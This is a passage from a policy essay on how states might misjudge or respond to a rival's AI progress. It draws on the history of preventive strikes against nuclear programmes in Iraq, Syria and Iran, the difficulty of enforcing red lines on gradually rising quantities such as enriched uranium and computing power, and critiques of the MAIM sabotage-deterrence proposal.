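Poor information can also lead a government to see a threat that isn't there. In another example from the AI Frontiers essay, American officials notice that China is stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud-computing service. Exaggerated estimates during the Cold War mostly cost money, but an exaggerated estimate of a rival's AI could do much more harm if the government responded with sabotage. In the bargaining models discussed earlier, suspicion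 of a hidden leap can lead to an attack without cause. A government that tries harder to avoid surprise will probably raise more false alarms, and it can't reduce both risks without better evidence.

### Seeing without understanding

Even if China's spies learned everything about American AI, including how good the unreleased models were, China might still not understand the consequences for its security. Delaney points out that predicting the effects of an unprecedented technology is far harder than tracking it.

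He thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. He expects Chinese awareness to grow, but thinks the Chinese establishment may still find talk of decisive advantages too futuristic to take seriously. The remaining 30 per cent includes both the chance that China fails to notice and the chance that it examines the evidence carefully and reasonably concludes that its nuclear weapons would protect it.

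Mistakes about what a fact implies are harder to correct than mistakes about the fact itself. Photographs could correct analysts who thought the Soviet Union had hundreds of intercontinental missiles, but they can't show whether a model that writes excellent software will let its owner win a war. Officials have to rely mostly on arguments about that question, and they will judge those arguments by what they already believe. Rendall and colleagues add that current tests of AI's abilities are imprecise and often fail to measure what they are meant to. Two governments with the same information could therefore reach quite different views of the balance of power.

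Repeated warnings that prove wrong may also weaken a later one that is right. In the late 1940s and early 1950s, Garthoff writes, American intelligence agencies repeatedly assessed a possible Soviet attack in worst-case terms, usually for a date one and a half to two years away, and the date kept moving back. In 1960 Air Force intelligence warned of a critical 24-month period in which Moscow might make the United States choose between war and surrender on a vital issue. The Cuban crisis did come within about that time, but it arose from Soviet weakness, and Moscow backed down. A minister who has heard several predictions that AI will transform everything within two years might reasonably pay less attention to the next one.

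Many people now argue in public that AI could give one country dominance, and governments read them. The analysts who underestimated Soviet missiles in the 1960s had no large group of outsiders telling them every week that the missiles might decide the future of the world. Governments therefore seem unlikely to be completely unaware of the possibility with AI. More plausibly, officials will hear the warning, be unable to tell whether it is true, and wait for clearer evidence. A later review may find that the evidence was already clear.

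### Would nuclear weapons make up for the mistake?

Even if a government misjudges AI completely, its nuclear weapons may protect it from the consequences. Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that nuclear weapons made economic size and conventional strength much less important to a state's survival. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but neither the United States nor China can safely invade it. If an AI-driven boom made one country ten times richer than its rival, the rival would still be unsafe to invade as long as it could destroy some of the richer country's cities.

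To gain a decisive advantage, the leader would need to destroy nearly all the rival's nuclear weapons at once or build a nearly perfect defence against them. Either would take a great deal of physical equipment, such as sensors, interceptors and missiles. Fearon stresses that putting an idea to use takes time, because someone has to design the equipment, build the factories and train the forces. The rival's spies could find evidence at each of these stages.

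The rival has cheap ways to make the leader's task harder. It could smuggle small nuclear devices into the leader's country, the way drugs are smuggled, and hide them there, or keep its missile submarines in a large lake where enemy ships can't follow. As in the earlier example of the 200 missiles, the leader has to succeed against every weapon, so each extra one lowers its chances.

Nuclear states also seem to watch for threats to their arsenals more closely than for other changes. Russia has developed a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon that missile defences can't stop, and Fearon thinks it did so partly out of worry about American missile defences. Those defences don't come close to stopping a Russian attack, so Russia apparently noticed a gradual threat and reacted to what it might become.

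Most of the countermeasures only help a state that has seen the need for them, which weakens this argument. A government that thinks of AI as ordinary software may not disperse its submarines or disconnect its command systems from other networks in time. Fearon considers this a minor problem for nuclear forces, because states that rely on them already have strong reasons to protect them, and he expects these states to respond as their rivals' chances of a successful first strike improve. He admits that how quickly and how well they respond will depend on politics and organisation.

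The weakness is greatest in cyberspace. The example of the 200 missiles assumed that each attack succeeds or fails independently, but a single flaw in a command network could expose or disable all of them, and the victim might not know about it. Fearon considers a country whose AI could find and remove every foreign intrusion into its own systems while disabling its enemy's communications. He thinks this could greatly strengthen the country's conventional forces for a time, but he doesn't know whether it is realistic or whether the enemy would find out beforehand. He is more confident that this wouldn't be enough against nuclear forces, because cutting their communications would disable them only temporarily. The attacker would also have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

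Rendall and colleagues doubt that anyone can rule out a disarming attack by a superintelligence. They compare people who speculate about it to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon would reply that a debate in which AI can do anything gives no guidance, because no policy could protect against such an AI. He concedes that a few imaginable abilities, such as controlling the minds of a country's leaders, would defeat every defence he proposes. His case is therefore strongest against AI that people can describe, and most versions of the unnoticed-advantage argument also rely on such AI.

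A secure nuclear arsenal would keep a state from being conquered, but it doesn't protect everything the state cares about. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so the state that cares more about the issue has an edge. He also thinks the first country to use AI well on the battlefield might be able to seize territory of marginal value. The leader could therefore use its growing strength on issues its rival doesn't care enough about to risk nuclear war. The rival could lose one such dispute after another and still might not notice how large the leader's advantage had become, because it would see that advantage only in disputes that weren't worth much.

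## What marked the moment when states attacked nuclear programmes?

Governments that feared a rival's nuclear weapons have launched preventive attacks even without a conspicuous event to set the date. Some nuclear programmes depended on a single reactor, which engineers would fuel and start on a particular date, and Israel bombed two reactors shortly before they could start. Other programmes grew gradually, as centrifuges produced a little more enriched uranium every month. If attackers needed a conspicuous event, they would keep putting off strikes on enrichment. But the United States and Israel have attacked Iran's enrichment programme twice, and no single technical event explains either date.

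### Reactors about to start

In the autumn of 1980, Israeli military intelligence expected Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad, to begin operating between July and November 1981, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Strike at Osirak*. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. Once the reactor was running on uranium fuel, bombing it would have spread fallout over Baghdad. According to the Israeli government's *Statement on the Bombing of the Iraqi Nuclear Facility* (1981), its sources expected the reactor to start up in early July or early September, and no Israeli government could have contemplated an attack after it had started.

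Start-up set this deadline because attacking the reactor afterwards would have been unacceptable. The deadline had little to do with how soon Iraq could have a bomb, for which Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Opera* gives estimates ranging from one or two years to five or ten.

Even with a deadline, Prime Minister Menachem Begin repeatedly postponed the attack. According to Time's *Attack*, his government cancelled a raid planned for February 1981 after his deputy, Yigael Yadin, objected. It cancelled another in March, and in May it postponed again because the opposition leader, Shimon Peres, objected to the timing. Then a former defence minister who disliked the plan told an opposition politician about it. At about the same time, Begin received two reports that Iraq could activate the reactor in the first week of July. On 5 June he ordered the attack for Sunday 7 June, when his government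 expected the 100 to 150 foreign experts at the site to be off work.

Begin kept postponing the attack, rather like the leader in the earlier example who always prefers to attack next month, though he did so partly because his colleagues had real objections. Unlike that leader, he could foresee when the reactor would start up, and that date limited how many delays he could accept.

Israel faced the same kind of deadline in 2007 with Syria's reactor at al-Kibar. Shoval and Limor (2018), in *After decade of silence, Israel confirms it hit Syrian nuclear site*, quote Amos Yadlin, then head of Israeli military intelligence, as saying everyone knew that the "window of opportunity" would close once the reactor was running. They report that the pace of construction determined when Israel would strike.

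Ynetnews' *Israel confirms attacking Syrian nuclear reactor in 2007* describes the months before the attack. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert saw the evidence in March and decided almost at once to attack before the reactor went hot and could contaminate the Euphrates. He asked President George W. Bush to bomb it, but Bush declined in July. Ehud Barak, who became defence minister that summer, agreed that Israel had to destroy the reactor but wanted to move more slowly. In early September, an American journalist asked the Israeli embassy in Washington whether Israel knew of a Syrian military reactor. A published story would have warned President Bashar Assad, who could have installed air defences or put a kindergarten next to the building. The security cabinet met on 5 September, and the planes took off that night.

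The journalist's question was a more clearly defined event than the reactor's start-up. American intelligence later judged that the reactor could have begun operating at any time, but that weeks or months of further testing were likely, according to a video text that Arms Control Wonk (2011) quotes. Israel knew roughly how long it could wait, and it stopped waiting because of the risk of a leak.

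Start-up was a deadline only for a government that had already decided to destroy the reactor. American officials also knew the reactor was nearing start-up, but they didn't attack. They accepted that it was a reactor, but they had found no other part of a weapons programme, and Bush remembered the weapons his administration had wrongly expected to find in Iraq.

### A programme that grows by degrees

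Uranium enrichment has no single moment equivalent to a reactor's start-up. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need. Iran's power station at Bushehr uses fuel enriched to 4.5 per cent, and weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90 per cent. Centrifuges raise the share gradually, and most of the work needed to reach weapons grade is done at the lower levels of enrichment.

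Engineers measure that effort as separative work. They give each kilogram of uranium a value that depends on its share x of uranium-235:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x)).

The work is the total value of the product and the waste, minus the total value of the uranium that went in. If the waste contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235 at every stage, the effort needed to make weapons-grade uranium divides like this:

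| Enrichment level reached | Share of the total work already done |
|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 71 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 90 per cent |
| 60 per cent | 98 per cent |

A state that waited for its rival to enrich uranium to 90 per cent would therefore be waiting for the last 2 per cent of the enrichment work. Inspectors can date a move to a higher enrichment level, but the stockpile at each level grows gradually. As it grows, the rival's breakout time, the time it would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, gets shorter.

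The Associated Press article *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* puts Iran's stockpile at 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a figure from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate. The agency has had no access to the bombed sites since June 2025, so the figure describes what Iran had before the first attack. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, said it could be enough for as many as ten bombs, or about 44 kilograms each. Iran must have passed the amount needed for one bomb, and later for two and three, on days that were otherwise unremarkable.

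Israel and the United States bombed Iran in June 2025. According to *Why is the US attacking Iran?* (Brunnstrom, 2026), one reason they gave was that Iran was getting too close to being able to produce a nuclear weapon. That description would have fit equally well a month earlier or a month later. Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu had said "None of us can afford to wait much longer" more than a decade before the attack, in a speech that the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann quotes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, a survey of such attacks. By June 2025, Iran had long since passed the red line that Netanyahu proposed in 2012.

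The long wait fits the idea that gradual progress makes an attack easy to postpone, but there are other possible explanations. Fuhrmann pointed out that an attacker would probably have to destroy half a dozen facilities in Iran, compared with one in Iraq or Syria. He also warned that Iran could retaliate by closing the Strait of Hormuz. After war began in 2026, Iran severely restricted shipping there, according to Khaleej Times' *What are Iran's seven conditions for ending war with US?* (2026).

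### Iran in 2026

The second attack, on 28 February 2026, is even harder to connect with a technical step. Davenport (2026) writes in *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks* that Iran had cleaned up some of the bombed sites, but that there was no sign it had restarted its most sensitive nuclear work. The day before the attack, the IAEA reported activity at Natanz and Fordow, Iran's enrichment sites, but couldn't establish its purpose without access (Associated Press, *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*, 2026). American and Iranian negotiators had met two days before the attack, and the Omani foreign minister, who was mediating, spoke of substantial progress.

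Brunnstrom lists five aims that President Trump gave for the attack, including stopping Iran's nuclear programme, containing its missiles and encouraging Iranians to overthrow their government. In a video released that day, Trump said Iran had rejected every chance to give up its nuclear ambitions and "we can't take it anymore" (ExchangeMonitor's *US strikes Iran over nuclear program* (2026)). This sounds like a government that had run out of patience, as the third view of gradual progress predicts, though leaders also say such things about decisions they made for other reasons.

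A senior American official complained that Iran could make 100 missiles a month and added, "we are not going to let them hit us first" (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US, Israel Attack Iran; Trump Vows ‘Massive, Ongoing’ Air Campaign*). Missile production is another gradual threat, but the fear of being hit first is an argument for preemption. It helps to justify attacking on a particular day, because a state that expects to be attacked has a reason not to wait.

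Opportunity probably explains the date of the attack better than Iran's nuclear work does. Israel said it had planned the attack with the United States for months, and the strikes of June 2025 had already greatly weakened Iran's air defences and military leadership, according to Fortune (2026). Novinite's *Why the US and Israel Struck Iran* adds that Israel had spent two years weakening Hamas and Hezbollah, Iran's allies, and that Netanyahu faced an election in October. The electoral motive is a commentator's inference, but the weakened defences are better documented and would have made an attack easier whatever Iran was doing with its uranium.

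After three months of war, the IAEA had made no major changes to its assessment of Iran's nuclear programme, according to Reuters' *First IAEA report on Iran’s nuclear programme since February shows little change* (2026). Its guidelines call for inspectors to verify highly enriched uranium every month, but it no longer knew how much Iran had or where it was. Bombing an unfinished reactor removes it, but bombing an enrichment programme can leave the uranium intact and end the inspections that kept track of it. In the bargaining models, a state that suspects a hidden leap may attack without cause, so the first strikes may have made later ones more likely.

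In June the United States and Iran signed an interim agreement under which Iran would dilute its highly enriched uranium (Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026)), but by November they were still negotiating an end to the war. Since the agreement, elections and American consent seem to have determined the timing of any new attack. Trump said he wouldn't launch one before the American midterm elections on 3 November, according to Reuters' *Draft US-Iran deal takes shape, with Hormuz reopening on the table*. Netanyahu wanted an operation before Israel's election, but Washington learned of it through a security operative's mistake and stopped it, according to a Channel 12 report cited in International Business Times' *Netanyahu Sought to Conduct an Operation in Iran Before Israel's Elections* (2026).

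At the end of November, Israel was reportedly "one step away" from attacking alone. World Israel News' *Israel nearly launched solo strike on Iran this week* (2026) cites Associated Press sources who said Israel called off the attack because American officials wouldn't help defend it against retaliation. Netanyahu's office dismissed the report as "fake news". If these accounts are right, Israel's plans changed several times in a few months while inspectors learned nothing new about the uranium.

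### Attacks that governments considered and dropped

A first nuclear test is highly conspicuous, and in the early 1960s American officials expected China to conduct one. President Kennedy seriously considered an attack. According to Fuhrmann, the options included using tactical nuclear weapons and sending Taiwanese saboteurs to the mainland. The United States didn't attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

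The political scientist Rachel Whitlark attributes the decision to the beliefs of the two presidents of the period. According to a Carnegie Endowment review of her work (2018), Kennedy's pessimism about the spread of nuclear weapons led him to weigh military options, while Johnson's optimism seems to have ruled them out on the eve of the test. American interest in attacking therefore fell as the test approached. The review, on the website of ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, also notes a few historical anomalies in the Johnson case. Fuhrmann's simpler explanation is that officials thought the military costs were too high.

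In *All Options on the Table*, Whitlark also applies her argument to programmes in North Korea, Iraq, Pakistan and Syria, and argues that leaders' beliefs matter more than institutions. If she is right, a change of leader can trigger an attack even when the stockpile has not changed. A leader can also change his mind. According to NDTV, Trump stopped Israel from killing Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in June 2025, but took part in the attack that killed him eight months later.

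The crisis over North Korea that peaked in 1994 began with inspections. The IAEA found irregularities at North Korean plants and asked for special inspections, and North Korea announced it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. William Perry, then the American defence secretary, later said his government had been "prepared to risk a war to stop it". Officials also thought the losses from a war would be too great, and a diplomatic bargain, the Agreed Framework, ended the crisis for a time.

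North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 and another in 2009, and nobody attacked it. Ynetnews summarises the Israeli view of American policy towards North Korea and Pakistan as "too early, too early—oops—too late". The leader in the monthly example also waits until it is too late, though each decision along the way seemed sensible. American officials may have judged throughout that an attack would be worse than a North Korean bomb, in which case their mistake, if they made one, wasn't about timing.

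India came closer to attacking Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi sought to destroy it in 1982 and 1984, and once approved a strike before calling it off at the last minute. Her successor, Rajiv Gandhi, took up the idea in 1986 and 1987. Fuhrmann reports that officials in New Delhi feared international condemnation. A clearer milestone might have helped those who wanted to attack, but it wouldn't have removed that fear. The Soviet Union had a clearer milestone in the 1970s, when it noticed what looked like preparations for a South African nuclear test. It asked the United States to help attack a key plant, but Washington didn't respond positively and no attack followed.

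### What predicts an attack, and what doesn't

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010) covers the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that an attack was more likely if the two states had fought before, if their foreign policy interests diverged, or if the state seeking the bomb was highly autocratic.

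The estimated effect of past violent conflict is 2.845 on the statistical model's scale, with a standard error of 1.006 and a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.9 to 4.8. The effect is therefore very unlikely to be zero but could be modest or very large. Other researchers reran the original code on the original data in 2020 and got the same numbers, which confirms the calculation but doesn't test whether different data would give similar results.

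These conditions show which programmes are in danger but give little indication of when an attack will come. Israel had fought Iraq in 1948 and 1973, and that history was the same in February 1981, when Begin cancelled the raid, as in June, when it went ahead.

Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that the prospect of retaliation or condemnation doesn't deter attackers, which seems to contradict the histories of China, North Korea and Kahuta. The finding may be compatible with those histories, because the data include attacks that governments only considered. Fear of retaliation might stop a government from launching an attack without stopping it from considering one.

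States have often attacked nuclear programmes during a war that was already under way. British commandos and Allied bombers attacked the heavy water plant in German-occupied Norway during the Second World War, Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in the 1991 Gulf War. Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on the nuclear facilities of states without nuclear weapons, but only a handful outside a war. A state that is already fighting has accepted most of the consequences that a peacetime attacker worries about, so it has much less need for a reason to act on a particular day.

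There have been too few peacetime attacks to establish a rule about timing. Israel bombed both reactors, and Olmert had Begin's example in mind, so the two cases aren't independent. Even if they were independent, and start-up dates governed only half of all such attacks, both cases would fit the pattern a quarter of the time. The evidence about motives comes largely from the attackers, who have an incentive to stress a respectable reason for their timing, such as protecting Baghdad from fallout, over an awkward one, such as a leak. Historians also can't count plans that left no record.

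Opportunity seems to have influenced the timing of attacks more than technical milestones did. In 1981, the approaching start-up of Iraq's reactor forced Israel to stop postponing its attack, and in 2007 the approaching start-up of Syria's reactor limited how long Olmert could wait for American help. The growth of Iran's programme gave its enemies a reason to attack, but weakened defences and American participation had more influence on when they did. Gradual growth therefore didn't protect Iran, though it may have delayed the attack until Iran had enough 60 per cent uranium for several bombs.

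### What AI lacks and what it shares

Iraq and Syria each had one building whose loss would set back its whole nuclear programme. By contrast, at least a dozen American laboratories develop advanced AI, and a company can keep copies of a trained model in several places. Bombing a data centre wouldn't spread fallout, so there is no date after which an attack becomes unthinkable. The closest equivalent would be the completion of an underground site, or perhaps the point at which hospitals and banks depend on the data centre, but neither necessarily happens on a particular day.

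AI has nothing like a test explosion either. A nuclear test proves to everyone that a weapon works, but the military value of a model that sets a benchmark record is still open to argument. No agency has the right to inspect both American and Chinese AI laboratories. Before the attacks, the IAEA could report Iran's stock of 60 per cent enriched uranium to the nearest hundred grams, whereas METR's confidence interval for one model's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours.

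AI resembles enrichment in that most of the work may be done early, before it causes alarm. A country that had trained very capable commercial models might need to do little more to adapt them for war, much as Iran had little left to do to reach weapons grade once it had enriched uranium to 60 per cent. The civilian purpose can also be genuine, or at least hard to disprove. France supplied Iraq's Osirak reactor exclusively for peaceful purposes and the IAEA monitored it, so many governments condemned Israel for bombing it. A state that attacked data centres would probably face the same reaction.

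The nuclear record is least helpful on the case that matters most for AI, the United States and China, because both have nuclear weapons. Some influential Americans called for strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and the Soviet Union seriously considered attacking Chinese nuclear facilities during a border crisis in 1969, but neither attack happened. The only attack on a nuclear-armed state's facilities in Fuhrmann's survey came in 1991, when Iraq, already at war, fired Scud missiles at Israel's reactor at Dimona and missed.

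## Can a red line be enforced on a quantity that rises gradually?

If a rival's gradual progress gives a government no clear moment to act, the government can try to create one by declaring a red line in advance, which is a limit with a threatened penalty for crossing it. Governments have drawn red lines around uranium stocks and missile programmes, and rivals have crossed them on days when little seemed to happen.

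A red line on AI progress is harder to comply with than one on a border. *Crossing the Red Line* separates deterrent threats, which aim to preserve the status quo, from compellent threats, which aim to change it in the threatener's favour. A country that warns its neighbour not to invade is asking it to keep doing nothing, while a country that warns its rival not to build better AI is asking it to halt work that thousands of engineers do every day, and a leader who complies has visibly given way.

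### What a red line needs

Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, describes a crisis as a contest between a challenger who looks for ways to advance without attacking and a defender who draws red lines to prevent such advances. He argues that four weaknesses in a red line invite the challenger to advance. The line may be arbitrary, so that a step beyond it looks no worse than the step before. Its wording may be imprecise. The defender may be unable to verify a crossing. The line may also be incomplete, so that the challenger can get the same result another way.

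Altman studied the Berlin blockade of 1948–49, the Cuban missile crisis and every land grab he could find since 1918. Two-thirds of the land grabs targeted a grey area, such as an island between two countries or an unclear stretch of border. He concludes that states can take such places with less risk of war and therefore try more often. The proportion alone is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because states also quarrel more over land whose ownership is unclear.

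A limit on a rising quantity tends to have all four weaknesses, but it can still work if the penalty is easy to impose. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is arbitrary, and few people think 51 is much more dangerous than 49. Drivers mostly respect the limit because the police can fine them without first deciding whether each case justifies the effort.

Suppose instead that each unit over a limit harms the threatener by 1, and that punishing the rival harms the threatener by 20. If the rival goes 1 unit over, the threatener would punish it only to prevent at least 19 units of later harm or to protect its reputation. The threatener could respond to the first crossing if punishing harmed it by only half a unit. Red lines on gradual quantities are therefore most believable when the penalty is small, but small penalties are the least likely to stop a determined rival.

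### Lines on Iran, North Korea and Syria

In September 2012 Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, drew a red line on a chart at the United Nations to show where the world should stop Iran's uranium enrichment. "Red lines don't lead to war; red lines prevent war," he said, in a passage reprinted in TheBlaze's *Despite What the Obama Administration Says, Red Lines Are Helpful*. He cited NATO's promise to treat an attack on one member as an attack on all, and President Kennedy's line in the Cuban missile crisis. Those lines prohibited distinct acts, attacking a NATO member and putting missiles in Cuba, whereas Iran's stock of uranium grew gradually.

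President Obama preferred a different line, that Iran must not have a nuclear weapon, while Netanyahu's was that it must not have the capability to make one. Hymans and Gratias argue that Netanyahu's position treats a sufficient quantity of highly enriched uranium as essentially equivalent to a bomb. Obama's line was easier to define, but Iran could come very close to a weapon without crossing it. Netanyahu's left more time to act, but it turned the question into how many kilograms of enriched uranium Iran had.

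Even the right number of kilograms was debatable. Suppose a bomb needs 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent, and a state starts from uranium already enriched to 20 per cent. How much it needs depends on how much uranium-235 it is willing to leave in the waste:

| Uranium-235 left in the waste | 20 per cent uranium needed for one bomb |
|---|---|
| 0.3 per cent | 114 kg |
| 5 per cent | 142 kg |
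| 10 per cent | 200 kg |

A state in a hurry would leave more uranium-235 in the waste, because that saves enrichment work. Two governments reading the same inspection report could therefore disagree about whether Iran had enough uranium for a bomb, even if inspectors had measured the stockpile exactly.

Iran eventually far exceeded all these figures, but Israel and the United States didn't attack until June 2025, almost thirteen years after the speech.

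Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, argues that governments prefer tangible indicators, and that early efforts to stop an Iranian bomb concentrated too much on where to draw the line and too little on what Iran wanted. Nephew (2019), in *The New Red Line on Iran Will Fail*, makes a related objection to lines based on breakout time. He calls such timelines arbitrary and thinks Iran would be more likely to build a bomb in secret facilities, which the timelines wouldn't cover. He would have preferred to protect inspectors' access.

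American officials couldn't agree on whether North Korea had reached the dangerous point. According to a War on the Rocks article, senior defence officials publicly assessed at least four times by 2015 that North Korea could put a nuclear weapon on a missile able to reach the United States. The Obama White House played these assessments down. The Trump administration then drew a red line, which the article calls shifting and imprecise, around a capability that its own defence department may have thought North Korea already had.

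Obama's red line on Syria concerned a much more distinct event. *Red Lines for War* (2015) opens with his statement of 20 August 2012, which warned Bashar al-Assad's government against moving or using a large amount of chemical weapons. "A large amount" left some room for argument, but a gas attack on a city is hard to mistake for ordinary shelling. A year later the American government concluded that Assad's forces had carried out such an attack. Obama threatened to strike, then accepted an agreement under which Syria would surrender its chemical weapons. Syrian forces later used chemical weapons again.

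Everyone knew when Syria had crossed the line, and for a few weeks Washington could trade its threat for a concession. Iran's crossing created no comparable period for bargaining. Many people remember the Syrian episode as a bluff, and it was one in the sense that the military penalty never came. A clear line can't give a leader the will to enforce it. In *When Redlines Fail*, Altman and Powers (2022) accept that an adversary can ignore a public line, but they don't think governments should stop drawing them.

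### Limits on chips and computing power

Computing power is the part of AI development that most resembles enriched uranium, because it comes from physical equipment that people can count. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes this comparison and reports a correlation of over 95 per cent between the computing power used to train AI models and their scores on standard tests. But that correlation covers a roughly thousandfold range of computing power, so it doesn't show that a model trained with 20 per cent more computing power than another is more dangerous. An enforceable line has to separate models that are about that close.

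A developer can also stay below a fixed limit and keep improving. Suppose a government threatens to respond if its rival trains a model with more than 100 units of computing power, and the rival uses 99. If better methods halve the computing power needed for any given capability each year, then after three years 99 units achieve what would have taken 792 at the start. To rule out the capability that originally worried it, the government would have to lower its limit to 12.5. The rival, which had obeyed the old limit throughout, would then be using nearly eight times the new one.

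A limit on the speed of individual chips has a simpler flaw. If the limit is 100 and a manufacturer sells chips that run at 95, a customer needs only about 5 per cent more of them to match chips that run at 100, though connecting the extra chips takes some additional work.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that developers can extend a model's abilities considerably after the main training run, through further training and through software that lets it act on its own. MIRI still favours drawing lines early, when advanced chips are manufactured or concentrated in data centres. Such lines would be easier to monitor and would leave more time to respond, though MIRI accepts that they would delay some of AI's benefits. They would also cover many projects that pose no threat, and the government that drew them would have to explain why it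 was ready to attack a data centre where nothing alarming had yet happened.

### When nobody knows where the danger starts

A red line looks less arbitrary if it marks a real danger. If both countries knew the point beyond which AI would escape human control, neither would need to be threatened to stop short of it. But nobody knows where such a point is, and this uncertainty can destroy cooperation even if everyone agrees that the point exists.

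Suppose two countries have ten risky AI projects each. Unless they close enough projects, a disaster will happen and each country will lose 30 units. A country loses 2 units for each project it closes.

If both countries know that ten closures are enough, they can close five each. Neither gains by keeping one more project open, since that would save 2 units and cause a loss of 30. Now suppose they know only that the necessary number is between 1 and 20, with every number equally likely. Keeping one more project open raises the chance of disaster by 5 percentage points, an expected loss of 1.5 units, and still saves 2. Each country therefore keeps that project, and the same reasoning applies to every other project, so both keep all ten. The disaster is then certain, and each loses 30 units, although they would have lost only 20 each by closing everything.

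Research could help even without finding the exact number. If the countries learned that it lay between 6 and 15, each closure within that range would reduce the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points, which is worth 3 units to each country. Two countries that had closed fifteen projects between them would then have no reason to reopen any, though they would still have to reach fifteen closures first.

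Red lines are more likely to work in this example because both countries fear the same disaster, whereas a decisive advantage would be a disaster only for the country that is behind. Even if both knew exactly how large a lead would be decisive, the leader might try to reach it because it would benefit from the advantage.

### What MAIM would punish

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is the best-known attempt to base deterrence on AI progress. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state has reason to fear a rival's superintelligence project because the rival might control the superintelligence and dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. They expect states to respond with sabotage, and they want governments to make the steps of escalation explicit so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. The steps are espionage, covert damage to training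 runs, open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, physical strikes, and finally threats to targets unrelated to AI.

"Superintelligence Strategy" is less definite about what would trigger the sabotage. It refers to a "bid" for unilateral dominance and to "destabilizing" projects, and says that a state can expect sabotage if any rival believes its project poses an unacceptable risk. It lists defining the thresholds for escalation among the problems it considers to have no tidy technical solution. When Kevin Frazier suggested in a Lawfare interview that superintelligent ability in cyberattack or biological weapons would be enough to trigger MAIM, co-author Dan Hendrycks replied that "it would depend".

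Their most specific candidate is an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research, as opposed to today's research by people with AI assistance. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if overlap and waste meant that research went only ten times as fast, they write, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

"Fully autonomous" has some of the appeal of the "no gas" rule from the Second World War, because none is easier to recognise than any particular amount. But most of the acceleration could arrive before the last people leave. Suppose AI does part of the research instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace:

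| Share of the research done by AI | Speed compared with people alone |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 2 times |
| 80 per cent | 5 times |
| 90 per cent | 10 times |
| 98 per cent | 50 times |

A laboratory could reach the tenfold speed that worries Hendrycks and colleagues while people still did a tenth of the work, and it would not have crossed a red line set at full automation. A rival judging from outside would have to distinguish 90 per cent automation from 100 per cent. MIRI also expects the speedup that AI gives researchers to increase smoothly, which would make it hard to show that the line had been crossed.

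### The objections

MIRI agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues that states won't stay passive while a rival builds superintelligence, but it lists seven conditions for successful deterrence and doubts that MAIM meets them. Three concern the red line. The rival must be unable to take the unwanted action without crossing the line, the threatener must be able to monitor it, and both must understand where it is.

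MIRI thinks autonomous research comes too late to serve as the red line, because a laboratory might go from acceptable use to a decisive weapon very quickly. But an earlier line would have to cover much ordinary development, since AI abilities tend to improve together. A model trained to write better commercial software, for example, will probably also be better at AI research. Developers can't predict how good their next model will be at finding security flaws, and a foreign government would know even less.

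Monitoring also depends on circular reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, but a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. MIRI thinks a state could avoid this problem only by threatening targets that aren't clearly connected with dangerous AI, which looks more like blackmail than deterrence.

Wildeford and Delaney question whether anyone would impose the penalty for crossing a red line. Most governments regard training AI as normal and firing missiles at data centres as outrageous, and they would have to reverse that judgement to enforce a red line. In 2018 the United States declared that it might respond to a damaging enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might therefore decide that sabotage was riskier than American superintelligence.

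Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, also doubted that the threat of sabotage would deter. A government that halted its AI programme to avoid sabotage would lose roughly as much as the sabotage would destroy, so it might as well continue. In a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr adds that neither side could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He sees "no obvious threshold at which to launch an attack" and expects superintelligence to emerge from a thousand small steps, which he thinks will calm leaders who might otherwise be tempted to strike.

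Yet he and his colleagues also warn that MAIM could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other with almost paranoid attention. Never attacking and attacking too easily may both be more likely when there is no threshold. A government with no agreed test might ignore nine real advances and then attack over a harmless tenth. Mazarr would therefore give up the threat and have both countries promise not to attack each other's AI. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mazarr's co-author Mueller (2026) have since proposed something similar. They want to deter attacks by making the American AI industry more resilient, which doesn't require anybody to identify a line.

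### Can a deliberately vague line deter?

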